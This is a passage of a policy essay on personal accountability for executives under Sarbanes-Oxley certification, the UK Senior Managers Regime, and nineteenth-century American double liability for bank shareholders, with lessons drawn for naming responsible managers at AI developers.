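Richard Scrushy, founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. According to the SEC's complaint, HealthSouth overstated its revenue by more than $2.6 billion between 1996 and 2002. The indictment included three counts of wilfully certifying false reports. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reported that fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, and that five of them, all former finance chiefs, testified against Scrushy.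 According to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, many lawyers thought the case an ideal test of the new crime. In June 2005, after a four-month trial, the jury acquitted him of all charges.

Fifteen guilty pleas left little doubt that the accounts were false, so the jury had to decide what Scrushy knew. The main witnesses on that point had confessed to the same fraud and could hope for lighter sentences by cooperating. Two years later Scrushy settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million, JURIST reported in *SEC settles Scrushy accounting fraud case for $81M* (2007). A civil case requires proof only that a claim is more likely true than not, so Scrushy could have to pay for the fraud without going to prison for it.

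By 2007, courts had convicted only three finance chiefs of directly violating the Act, according to CFO magazine (2007), but prosecutors had used the Act's new securities fraud offence in more than 50 cases. That offence carries up to 25 years and requires no signature, so a prosecutor who can prove the fraud rarely needs the certificate. There is no good total for section 906 convictions since then. But in 2017 a jury convicted Brian Block, former finance chief of the property company American Realty Capital Properties, on two counts of submitting false certifications. GlobeSt (2017) reported that the jury also convicted him of securities fraud, conspiracy and false filings. He received a total sentence of 18 months.

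Civil enforcement has been rarer than the statute would suggest. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) says that Section 302 covers negligent officers as well as dishonest ones, but calls enforcement against the chiefs of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen SEC actions over false certificates from 2020 to 2024, mostly against people at small companies. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2024 alone. In more than twenty years it has apparently brought one case based only on a knowingly false certificate, and none based only on a negligent one.

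For a while the SEC had a legal excuse for bringing few cases over false certificates. In its case against Angelo Mozilo, who ran the mortgage lender Countrywide, a federal judge ruled that a false certificate was not a violation in its own right. Naked Capitalism's *More on the Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2011) quoted the ruling and asked whether it had discouraged the SEC. But a federal appeals court decided the opposite in *SEC v. Jensen* in 2016 (McLaughlin and Cohn, 2016), and the years with fewer than two dozen actions came after that decision.

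The SEC has shown how it could pursue an officer who signs without reading. In *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, Posner describes an SEC complaint alleging that a chief executive signed a report and its certificate without reading either. The case was otherwise flagrant, involving forged auditors' reports, but Posner points out that the SEC could bring the same charge in much milder cases.

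Coates and Srinivasan cite an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that 15% of American public companies commit fraud in any given year, which would mean several hundred companies. Even if there were only 300, a rough calculation from about five certification cases a year gives an officer of one of them less than a 2% annual chance of facing such a case. The executive who skips a precaution in the earlier example had a 20% chance of detection, so the penalty for false certification would have to be more than ten times as severe to deter equally well. The SEC and prosecutors also pursue these officers for fraud itself, so their total risk is higher, but the certificate adds very little to it.

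Juries are an obstacle whatever the charge. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (2024) reports that more than a dozen prosecutions of individuals after scandals at BP, Volkswagen, General Motors and Boeing produced one prison sentence. Long sentences were available, but the cases failed because judges and juries would not convict or appeal courts overturned the convictions, even where the proof was strong.

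### Whether the accounts got better

Company accounts became more reliable after Sarbanes-Oxley on most of the measures that Coates and Srinivasan review. Restatements, in which a company corrects its past accounts, rose sharply as scrutiny increased and then fell as sharply. Later restatements also involved smaller sums and were more often due to honest mistakes. The share of detected corporate frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. Cohen, Dey and Lys found that managers increasingly inflated their reported profits from 1987 to 2002 through accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and that this dropped sharply afterwards. Managers partly replaced this method by altering the business itself to hit their targets, for example by cutting discretionary spending.

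It is much harder to show that certification caused any of this. Congress also created a new body to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and put independent directors in charge of hiring them. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules at about the same time, and investors had just had a bad scare. Since the Act covered all large public companies, researchers had no comparable group of companies that were not subject to it.

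Section 404 is the exception, because companies worth less than $75 million did not have to comply. Peter Iliev compared companies just above that line with companies just below it in 2004. The rule raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million, and led companies to report profits more cautiously. When the SEC postponed the deadline for small companies, their shares rose, so investors apparently thought the rule cost those companies more than it was worth. For large companies the cost was small and falling. Fortune 1000 companies spent an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying about $350,000 for the auditor's attestation.

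There is little evidence about the certificates themselves. Griffin and Lont compared the size of share price moves, in either direction, around certification dates with those around the same companies' earlier reports, and found that investors did respond. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that certification was a non-event for the companies that certified. Coates and Srinivasan could not reconcile the two findings. They write that the certificates "seem to have helped", but the study they cite next compares companies on either side of the $75 million threshold, which tests section 404 rather than certification.

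A better clue comes from the Netherlands, which adopted a version of section 302 without requiring an auditor's attestation. Van de Poel and Vanstraelen found that companies that complied in 2004 and 2005 had fewer suspicious accounting adjustments. But companies could opt out by explaining why, and those that complied may already have been more careful.

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School was an early sceptic, arguing in the Cato Institute's *Quack Corporate Governance* that the data gave no reason to expect the Act's governance rules to improve companies. That was a fair reading of the research then available, and it still mostly holds for certification. It holds less well for section 404, because Iliev and others have since found better accounts where the rule applied.

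Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of companies that later had to make a serious correction to their accounts had reported a weakness in their controls beforehand. With Wu, they then found that the companies that had not reported a weakness faced fewer lawsuits, fewer SEC penalties and less turnover of managers than those that had. Managers who had reported nothing could plausibly say they had not known, so a good part of the advantage of ignorance that the Act had tried to remove survived in practice.

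Some companies stopped filing accounts rather than comply with the Act. Leuz and colleagues counted 370 companies that stopped filing by deregistering their shares in 2002–2004, compared with 114 in 1998–2001. They were mostly small and weak, with poor accounts, so investors overall may not have lost much. Piotroski and Srinivasan found that fewer foreign companies listed in New York and that some smaller ones went to London, while larger companies from poorer countries still came. The decline in new American listings began before the Act. Today's complaints are mostly about the auditor's attestation. Cunningham (2025) asked a House subcommittee for a reassessment specifically of section 404(b), which requires it. Executives have objected much less to certifying the accounts, perhaps because doing so has harmed so few of them.

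### Signatures from below

The Act requires only the two top officers to sign, but companies have added signatures from people beneath them, a practice called sub-certification. Before each report, division heads, accountants and lawyers sign internal statements that the figures from their part of the company are right and that they have passed on any problems. The chief executive relies on these statements when signing. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *SEC Orders CEOs and CFOs to Certify Past Filings* (2002), advised clients in the first weeks to adopt a process "to support and substantiate the oath" and to keep a record of it. The accounting firm EY, which surveyed 102 companies with the Society for Corporate Governance in late 2025, calls sub-certification standard practice.

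Having division heads sign statements to support the chief executive's certification has some merit. It gives each of them a fixed moment at which to object, and a refusal is hard for the chief executive to ignore or later deny. But the statements protect the chief executive whether or not anybody checked anything. Forty clean statements from subordinates are about the best evidence of honest belief that an officer accused of lying could have, and a subordinate who signs carelessly risks losing a job but not the penalties of section 906. At HealthSouth, the five finance chiefs would presumably have signed every quarter, which would have made Scrushy's defence even easier.

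Sub-certification probably catches some error and neglect, does nothing about a conspiracy, and produces a lot of paperwork. Surveys of companies about their own procedures can't show how much error and neglect it catches or how much of it is only paperwork. It would help to know how often someone refuses to sign and what happens next. If nobody at a large company has refused in ten years, signing has most likely become a formality.

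### From accounts to AI safety

An accountant can call a set of accounts false because there are agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt. Outside auditors apply those rules, and the board that inspects the auditors had more than 600 staff and a $180 million budget when Coates and Srinivasan wrote. There are no equivalent rules for judging a claim that an AI model is safe. If a model refuses a thousand test requests for help with a virus, one expert may take that as good evidence that it is safe, while another thinks the testers didn't try hard enough. A prosecutor would have to prove both that the claim was false and that the officer knew it was, and the Scrushy prosecution failed on the question of knowledge alone.

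A safety certificate is also partly a forecast, and auditors have forecast poorly even when they have agreed rules. Deloitte gave the investment bank Bear Stearns a clean report on January 28, 2008, and the bank failed on March 14. Desai, Rajgopal and Yu found that before the financial crisis, auditors in general showed no ability to identify risky banks, but investors betting against bank shares did.

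The part of section 302 about controls would transfer to AI better than the part about accuracy, for the same reason that SB 1047's clause on the officer's own checks would have been the easier one to enforce. An AI executive could also certify who in the company objected to a release and whether those objections reached the board. Sub-certification might be more useful for AI than for accounting, because a testing team head's refusal to sign would give prosecutors evidence they otherwise lack when an officer claims to have known nothing.

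False accounts cheat a company's own investors, so investors punish bad news about the accounts. In a study by Hammersley and colleagues, share prices fell by about 0.95% when companies disclosed a serious weakness in their controls. Of the companies that disclosed one, 59% had fixed it within a year. Much of the Act's force comes from this pressure, and very little from prison. But an AI disaster would mostly hurt people with no connection to the company. In the earlier example, shareholders gain when the company refuses the precaution, so an honest certificate admitting the refusal ought, if anything, to raise the share price.

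## The UK Senior Managers Regime for banks

Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered UK banks since March 2016, each bank tells regulators which named person is responsible for each part of its business. If that part breaks the rules, the regulators can fine the person, or ban them from the industry, for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not have to prove that the manager lied or knew anything was wrong, whereas prosecutors must show that an officer knew a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate was false to convict them of signing it. The regulators are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets.

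### Why Parliament wanted names

In 2008 the British government rescued several banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland and HBOS, but very few of the people who had run them were penalised. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, fined and banned one senior HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its corporate lending. It also tried to fine John Pottage, who had run the British wealth management arm of the Swiss bank UBS, £100,000 for not fixing its controls soon enough. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2012 because the regulator had not proved he had acted unreasonably.

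A parliamentary commission reported the next year that senior bankers had escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes these words as the reason for the reform. When a whole board approves a disastrous takeover, each director can say that the others agreed and that the executives supplied the figures. The commission wanted one person to be answerable as well, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", but it didn't want to abolish the board's joint responsibility or stop managers delegating.

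Under the old system, regulators also had to approve close to 14,800 people at banks and insurers, and critics thought that so many decisions distracted them from the people who mattered most. By 2020 the PRA's list of posts needing approval had shrunk to about 7,850.

### How a manager becomes answerable

The PRA or the FCA must approve anyone taking one of the top jobs at a bank, which the rules call senior management functions. These include the chief executive, the finance chief, the heads of risk and operations, and some part-time directors, such as the chairs of the board and its audit committee. The bank must first conclude that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and get references covering six years from previous employers. The regulators then review the papers and interview about 5% of candidates. By late 2020 the PRA had never formally refused anybody, though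 firms withdrew 98 applications in a single year, some presumably after a regulator indicated concerns.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they answer for. Some duties come with the post. For example, the head of operations answers for the bank's technology. The rules also list responsibilities that the bank must divide among its senior managers, such as its culture, its whistleblowing procedures and its use of outside suppliers. The bank also draws up a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and should expose any gap between them.

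Conduct rules apply to almost everyone who works at a bank. Staff must act with integrity, take due care and be open with the regulators. Senior managers have extra duties, including taking reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, and taking reasonable care over what they delegate.

The statutory duty of responsibility applies when a bank has broken a rule. A regulator can act against a senior manager if it shows that the breach happened in that manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps a person in the post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The PRA considers the size and complexity of the bank, how long the manager had been in post and how well they monitored the people they delegated to. Ignorance helps only if a competent person in the same job would also have been ignorant. A manager therefore gains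 little by not asking questions, whereas SB 1047's oath and Sarbanes-Oxley both left some of that advantage in place.

Financial firms in Britain also may not pay fines that the FCA imposes on their employees, or insure against such fines. This blocks the most direct way to offset a personal penalty, although a firm can still pay a higher salary for a riskier post.

### The burden of proof, and the crime of wrecking a bank

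Parliament originally passed a stricter rule in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A regulator would have had to prove only that the bank had broken a rule in the manager's area, and the manager would then have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The appeal of this approach is easy to see after the Pottage case. In October 2015 the Treasury, which was planning to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms, announced that it would drop this reversal of the burden of proof. A 2016 act put the burden back on regulators before the reversal had taken effect.

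It is hard to know how much this weakened deterrence. Suppose regulators punish 20% of careless managers and 5% of careful ones when regulators bear the burden of proof, and 40% and 10% when managers bear it. The gap between the two rates, which gives managers a reason to take care, then doubles from 15 percentage points to 30. But if careful managers often keep poor records, and regulators punish 25% of them under the reversed burden, the gap stays at 15 points and all managers face a higher risk of punishment. Managers would have responded to the reversed burden partly by taking more care and partly by keeping more records.

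The 2013 act also created a crime, which did take effect, in March 2016. A senior manager commits it by making a decision, agreeing to it or failing to try to stop it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. Their conduct must fall far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that post, and the decision must cause the bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years.

Nobody is known to have been charged with the offence of causing a bank to fail. Few British banks have failed since 2016, and the best-known case, the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, followed a run on its American parent. Even if a bank failed because of decisions made in Britain, prosecutors would have to identify one decision among thousands and prove that it caused the failure. The offence also applies only after a bank fails, so the rarity of failures weakens the threat of prosecution.

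### A letter that TSB's technology chief should have questioned

The retail bank TSB had 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a version of Sabadell's platform, which SABIS, a Sabadell subsidiary, would build and run. It moved almost everything in one weekend, from 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, as did branch technology. The failures affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

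TSB had documented in advance that its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the migration. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca quotes from his statement of responsibilities, which covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with the supplier, SABIS, which he knew well, having run its Spanish company before he joined TSB. TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability.

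TSB had first planned to switch in November 2017, and Abarca played a major part in postponing the move. But after the few services that moved early ran into problems, he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, though some tests were unfinished. Three of the four suppliers that SABIS considered critical had sent it written assurances, most of them with tasks still outstanding. The fourth supplier's assurance came on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to commit to the move and give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system.

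Abarca never asked SABIS for an updated letter. On 17 April he signed a statement for the board. Its only paragraph on SABIS ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter, so the directors relied on him. The board went ahead the next day.

The PRA concluded that parts of the letter described good intentions and expectations rather than finished work. It found that Abarca had relied on the letter too heavily and should have checked whether SABIS had critically assessed its own suppliers' assurances. It said his conduct "fell outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. An oath like the one in SB 1047 would not have made him liable, because he presumably believed what he signed.

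The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual income of £777,357, or £116,600, and took off 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, five years after the failure. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times as much. A manager who expects a bonus worth more than 15% of a year's income for finishing on time would gain financially by going ahead, even if certain of being caught. The damage to Abarca's reputation was probably worse than the fine, because anyone thinking of hiring him can read some 30 pages about the questions he failed to ask.

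The action against Abarca was the first for a breach of the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers, according to the law firm Linklaters. Another firm, Macfarlanes, noted that it rested on the assurance Abarca had given the board. It was still unclear how regulators would treat a manager who had signed nothing and whose subordinates had made the mistakes. That uncertainty matters because Parliament designed the regime for people who claim not to have known.

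### Few investigations, fewer fines

The FCA has published two sets of figures on investigations into senior managers in answers to freedom-of-information requests, one in its *Reference Case Number* reply of 2022 and the other in a later reply. The periods overlap by about three months and the totals of open cases do not reconcile, so the two sets cannot be added together.

| Investigations into senior managers | March 2016 to March 2022 | January 2022 to autumn 2024 |
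|---|---|---|
| Opened | 71 | 24 |
| Closed | 24 | 32 |
| Ended in a fine or public censure | 2 | 2 |
| Ended in a ban | 1 | 0 |
| Ended in a formal undertaking | 1 | 0 |
| Closed without formal action | 20 | 28 |
| Still open at the end | 47 | 23 |

In the later period the FCA also dropped the alleged breaches of the regime from two cases before it closed them. Leaving those out, 28 of 30 cases ended without formal action, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) put at 93%. That outcome can include a private warning or closer supervision. But the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had told a House of Lords committee that only a third of cases should end without formal action. Its chair, Ashley Alder, admitted that the regulator had historically investigated nearly everything it received.

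The FCA has since become more selective. It opened one investigation into a senior manager in the first ten months of 2024, against 11 in the whole of 2023. Later the law firm Ashurst counted seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, among 45 individuals in newly opened cases. According to Linklaters, 44% of all FCA cases closed in 2025/26, not only those about senior managers, ended without action.

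The best-known target has been Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the regulators fined him about £642,000 for his response to an anonymous whistleblower's letter (Global Relay). In 2023 the FCA banned him and fined him £1.8 million for approving a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two years later a tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million. In response to rulings like this one, the FCA proposed changing its penalty rules so it can fine individuals more (Umesh, 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*).

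The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020. It says it uses the regime mainly in supervision, to get things done. When it sends a bank a list of problems, it asks which senior manager is "on the hook" for each, in the words of its then head, Sam Woods. A low number of fines could mean either that managers are fixing problems before anyone needs to punish them or that the threat of punishment is empty.

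Banks and insurers must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In the first four and a half years they reported 16 cases involving senior managers, or roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the total modest. This may be because senior managers rarely break the rules, but it seems at least as likely that firms are slow to report their own bosses.

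### What managers say about the regime

People who say the regime works usually cite the PRA's 2020 evaluation, in which about 95% of respondents said it had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour. The PRA sent a voluntary survey to a cross-section of 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part of the survey went to the senior manager who oversaw the regime at each firm, and the other went to the team that ran it. The figure was 94% among the managers and 96% among the teams.

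The respondents were giving their regulator their opinion of its rules, and their job included implementing those rules. The PRA acknowledged this problem and advised caution. The question was also about the industry in general, and the share reporting an improvement fell to 83% when managers were asked about their own working practices and those of their close colleagues. Nobody surveyed similar firms outside the regime, so the answers do not show how much of the improvement came from the regime rather than from other changes affecting banks after 2008. Interviews published in 2019 by UK Finance, the banks' trade association, were also mostly positive but have the same weakness.

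The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because junior staff have less reason to exaggerate the regime's benefits, although the mix of firms surveyed changed over those years.

Pay records are less open to bias than opinions. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they cut someone's bonus. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) looked for evidence that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent but could not confirm either effect.

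Half the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. For a bank, that might mean fewer reckless takeovers, or more committees and fewer loans to small businesses. The survey did not distinguish between these effects. Some firms attributed part of the caution to uncertainty about how much they had to document.

Australia copied the idea in its Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which began with the four largest banks in July 2018 and reached the others a year later. Banks had to register their accountable executives and hold back part of those executives' bonuses for four years. The regulator could disqualify an executive, but only the bank could be fined, by up to A$210 million. In December 2019 the regulator began investigating whether Westpac had broken the regime's rules in a money-laundering scandal, and in 2021 it closed the investigation without finding a breach.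 A broader regime replaced this one for banks in March 2024. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University studied the Australian regime's effect on risk management and risk culture, and their conclusions were broadly favourable. Their study was closer to measuring risk than the PRA's survey was, but improvements in a bank's procedures and culture don't show how much less likely it has become to fail.

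Surveys of regulated managers support the claim that managers know more clearly what they are responsible for, but they do not measure risk. At TSB, the migration went wrong even though responsibilities were clear. Measuring the effect on risk would require comparing losses, outages or misconduct at banks inside and outside such regimes, while accounting for the higher capital requirements and tighter bonus rules introduced in the same years. For rare disasters, even that would take decades.

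### Halving the paperwork

Ten years after the regime began, the British government decided that it cost too much. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets out a joint aim with the two regulators to cut the regime's burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability strong. Most of the cuts are to the rules for staff below senior managers. Each year, firms have to assess every employee whose job could do serious harm and certify them as fit for it. Several of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation said that certification had become a formality that added little to their own records. Most of the 58 were firms and trade bodies that stood to save money from the cuts. A small minority of respondents argued that certification spread a sense of responsibility to less senior staff.

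Sub-certification under Sarbanes-Oxley is much the same practice, so some of it has probably become a formality too.

The Treasury intends to remove certification from the statute and let the regulators replace it with lighter rules. It will also let them accept notification of some senior appointments that now need their prior approval. Some changes needed no legislation. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists adjustments to criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities, most of which took effect on 24 April. The PRA had already cut its median time for deciding on a senior manager from 62 days to 28, according to its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026).

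The larger proposals followed on 22 October. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) said that far fewer roles would face enhanced checks. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them, which implies a present cost of roughly £430 million. The FCA concedes that regulators could have less information and fewer means of prevention, which would raise risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* worry most about the appointments that firms will only have to notify regulators about. If Parliament passes the necessary bill, the changes should start in the second half of 2027.

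The reformers are keeping the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules, and with them the named people and the reasonable-steps test. They are dropping many annual signatures. A legislator copying the regime for AI could start with the parts they are keeping.

### When a bank's managers use AI

British regulators expect the senior managers who already answer for each part of a bank to answer for the AI used there, and have not created a separate senior post for AI. They took the same approach earlier with algorithmic trading and crypto assets. Since 2024 the PRA has also expected larger banks to name a senior manager for the risk that their models, including AI models, are wrong. In early 2026 the FCA was paying attention to how senior managers can carry out their duties when their firms use AI, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). By October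 it had found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expected enforcement to follow.

The TSB case suggests what reasonable steps might mean when a bank uses AI. Suppose a bank's head of operations lets an AI agent decide customers' complaints, and the developer has supplied a letter saying that it tested the model thoroughly. Relying on that letter alone would be like relying on the one from SABIS. The head of operations would be wise to have the agent tested on the bank's own complaints, have staff check a sample of its decisions, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model. They would also need a way to switch the agent off and go back to human staff, the kind of fallback TSB gave up. No tribunal has yet ruled on a case like this, so the standard could turn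 out looser or stricter. But the PRA has been clear that senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities to suppliers, which would include an AI developer.

The regime puts some indirect pressure on AI developers, because a bank manager with a personal stake will ask them for evidence about the harm their systems might do to the bank and its customers. But the manager has no reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a virus.

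### Naming the managers of an AI developer

A developer could write its own statements of responsibilities, and a regulator could hold people to them. The table sketches one way to divide the work.

| Post | Would answer for | Reasonable steps might include |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Releasing a model, and the budget for safety | Reading the test results and recording why they overruled an objection |
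| Head of training | Starting and continuing large training runs | Deciding beforehand what results would halt a run |
| Head of safety testing | Whether the tests could find dangerous abilities | Using outside testers and reporting unfinished tests as unfinished |
| Head of security | Preventing theft of the model | Commissioning mock break-ins and fixing the weaknesses they expose |
| Head of product | Misuse after release | Keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw the model within hours |
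| Chair of the board's safety committee | The route by which bad news reaches the board | Meeting the testing team without the chief executive present |

Unlike SB 1047's oath, a reasonable-steps rule could make senior managers liable without proof of what they believed. The head of safety testing could be liable for careless testing, and the chief executive for accepting a summary that a sensible person would have questioned.

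The statements would also change who has to refuse a request for more safety testing. If the head of safety testing asks for three more months and the chief executive refuses, the head of safety has probably taken a reasonable step, and the chief executive has a written refusal to answer for. In most AI companies today, such an exchange might leave no record outside a chat log. For this to work, the chief executive's statement has to include the release decision. Otherwise the blame falls on the head of safety, who controls neither the budget nor the launch date. Abarca is the only TSB executive the regulators fined, although the whole board voted for the move.

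Filling that post could be hard. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not caused them trouble in recruiting, but a few struggled to find heads of operations, whose responsibilities are especially broad. Several firms told the Treasury that the British system put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This may matter for AI companies, since most of the people who run the leading ones work in America.

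The test is weaker where there is no established profession to compare a manager with. Hundreds of banks have technology chiefs and have moved customers between systems, so the PRA can say what a competent technology chief does. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If none of them buys the $5 billion precaution from the earlier example, a manager who skips it has behaved like everyone else in the post, and a tribunal might well call that reasonable. A regulator could set a higher standard in its rules, but it would need to know what to require.

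Banking regulators also have powers that nobody has over AI developers. A bank manager's duty of responsibility applies only when the bank has broken a rule, and the PRA has extensive rules on matters such as outsourcing. SB 53 is a weak substitute, requiring large developers in California to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A legislature could make a named manager accountable for each part of a framework. But the company would still write the framework, and its managers would want to include fewer commitments if they were personally accountable for them.

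Supervision is harder to replace. PRA staff meet banks regularly, see internal documents and can ask who is responsible before anything goes wrong. New York's planned AI office will sit inside the regulator that licenses the state's banks, but it will not approve the managers of AI companies. Without an approval requirement, there is also no simple way to ban someone. A banned banker cannot return to a senior post because a bank needs the regulator's consent to appoint them, and a bank that ignored this could lose its permission to operate. AI companies need no such permission in Britain, California or New York, so a legislature would have to create a separate ban and decide which jobs and companies it covered.

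Because banks need permission to operate in Britain, British regulators also have power over executives abroad. If an executive at a foreign parent company has significant influence over a bank in London, the Prudential Regulation Authority can require that person to seek its approval as a senior manager. The parent has reason to comply because it wants to keep its British bank. A British AI regulator that had no licence to withhold could name the head of a developer's London office as the responsible executive, but that person may have no say in what the company trains or releases in San Francisco.

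## Bank managers who stood to lose their own property

American banking history offers a kind of comparison that the Senior Managers Regime lacks. From the 1860s to the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had to pay creditors from their own money if the bank failed. State laws and family circumstances left some bankers less exposed than others in similar positions. Economists treat these differences as natural experiments, in which circumstances put people under different rules roughly as a researcher would in a trial.

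### Double liability and the date of a wedding

Under double liability, the shareholders of a failed bank lost their investment and could owe the same amount again to its depositors and other creditors. Someone who had invested $10,000 could lose $20,000. Congress imposed this rule on national (federally chartered) banks in the 1860s, and most states imposed it on the banks they chartered. The regulator did not have to prove that a shareholder had done anything wrong. Shareholders could not escape liability by selling their shares once they knew the bank was insolvent, because courts treated such sales as void.

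A bank's president was often one of its largest shareholders. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies New England's national banks between 1867 and 1880. In the roughly 100 cases where the president's shareholding could be traced, it averaged 20% of the bank, and the median was 12%. Presidents earned a flat salary, with no bonuses or options, and double liability on their shares gave them a lot to lose if the bank failed.

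The natural experiment comes from marriage law. Under the common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed acts that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. VoxEU's *Bankers liability and risk taking* gives the example of a banker with $100 who marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, he loses the $75 and may owe another $75. If the couple married before the act, creditors can collect the full amount owed from the household's remaining $125. If they married afterwards, creditors can take only the husband's remaining $25.

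Two bankers of the same age in the same county could therefore face different losses because one had married a few years later, or had lost his first wife and remarried. Of the presidents the acts protected, 45% had remarried, compared with 11% of the others. Koudijs and colleagues compared banks in the same state or county and adjusted for the president's age and his age at first marriage. They found no sign that future bankers had delayed their weddings to gain protection. A bank's size and borrowing did little to predict whether its next president would be protected, so there was little sign that riskier banks preferred protected presidents.

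### Riskier loans and larger losses

Banks with protected presidents lent more for each dollar that shareholders had put in, so they had less capital per dollar lent to absorb losses. They reported as many overdue loans as other banks but wrote off fewer of them, which let them keep paying dividends. A financial panic in 1873 began a depression that lasted until 1878, and these banks came through it in worse shape. The table gives the estimates from comparing banks in the same county.

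| Measure | Average bank | Difference with a protected president |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $1 of capital, before the panic | $1.34 | 9 cents more |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | 4 points more |
| Mortgages, which national banks could not normally make, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | 3 points more |
| Profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | 4 to 5 points less |
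| Change in deposits, 1873 to 1878 | Almost none | 12% lower |
| Change in lending, 1873 to 1878 | Down about 10% | 8% lower |

These effects are moderate, and the average bank still made money over the depression. Some of the estimates are imprecise. Protected presidents were about ten years younger than the others, and adjusting for age cuts the 9 cents to 7. Among banks that changed presidents, the difference was about 4.5 cents. The best reason to believe the result is that the effects on lending and losses were strongest for the presidents the acts protected most, those whose wives came from relatively rich families.

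Elijah Drew, who opened the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872, was one of these presidents. He held about $45,000 of its shares, and his wife was heir to $250,000. An examiner complained repeatedly about low cash reserves and creative bookkeeping, and loans that Drew passed off as safe turned out to depend on property speculation in Houston. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew, partly because he had personally guaranteed many of the loans, and recovered nothing. His main asset was a hotel worth less than its debts. His wife had promised to support the bank but changed her mind when she learned the size of the losses.

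Regulators limited loans to a single borrower and loans against real estate, but they enforced the limits weakly. Their only sanction was to revoke the bank's charter, which they seldom did. Presidents with more of their own wealth at stake still made fewer of these illegal loans. Personal exposure may therefore make people obey a safety rule that the state hardly enforces. The penalties in California's SB 53 are small enough that personal exposure could also improve AI companies' compliance with that law.

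Exposed bankers might also have been too cautious and refused loans that society needed. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues checked 1870 records of about 900 manufacturing firms for steam power, which required a large upfront investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the presidents managing that capital had protection. Protected presidents do not seem to have lent more in total either, since they mostly replaced shareholders' money with deposits. This is weak evidence about innovation in general because it covers only one technology, but it does not support the fear that personal liability stifles investment.

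### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

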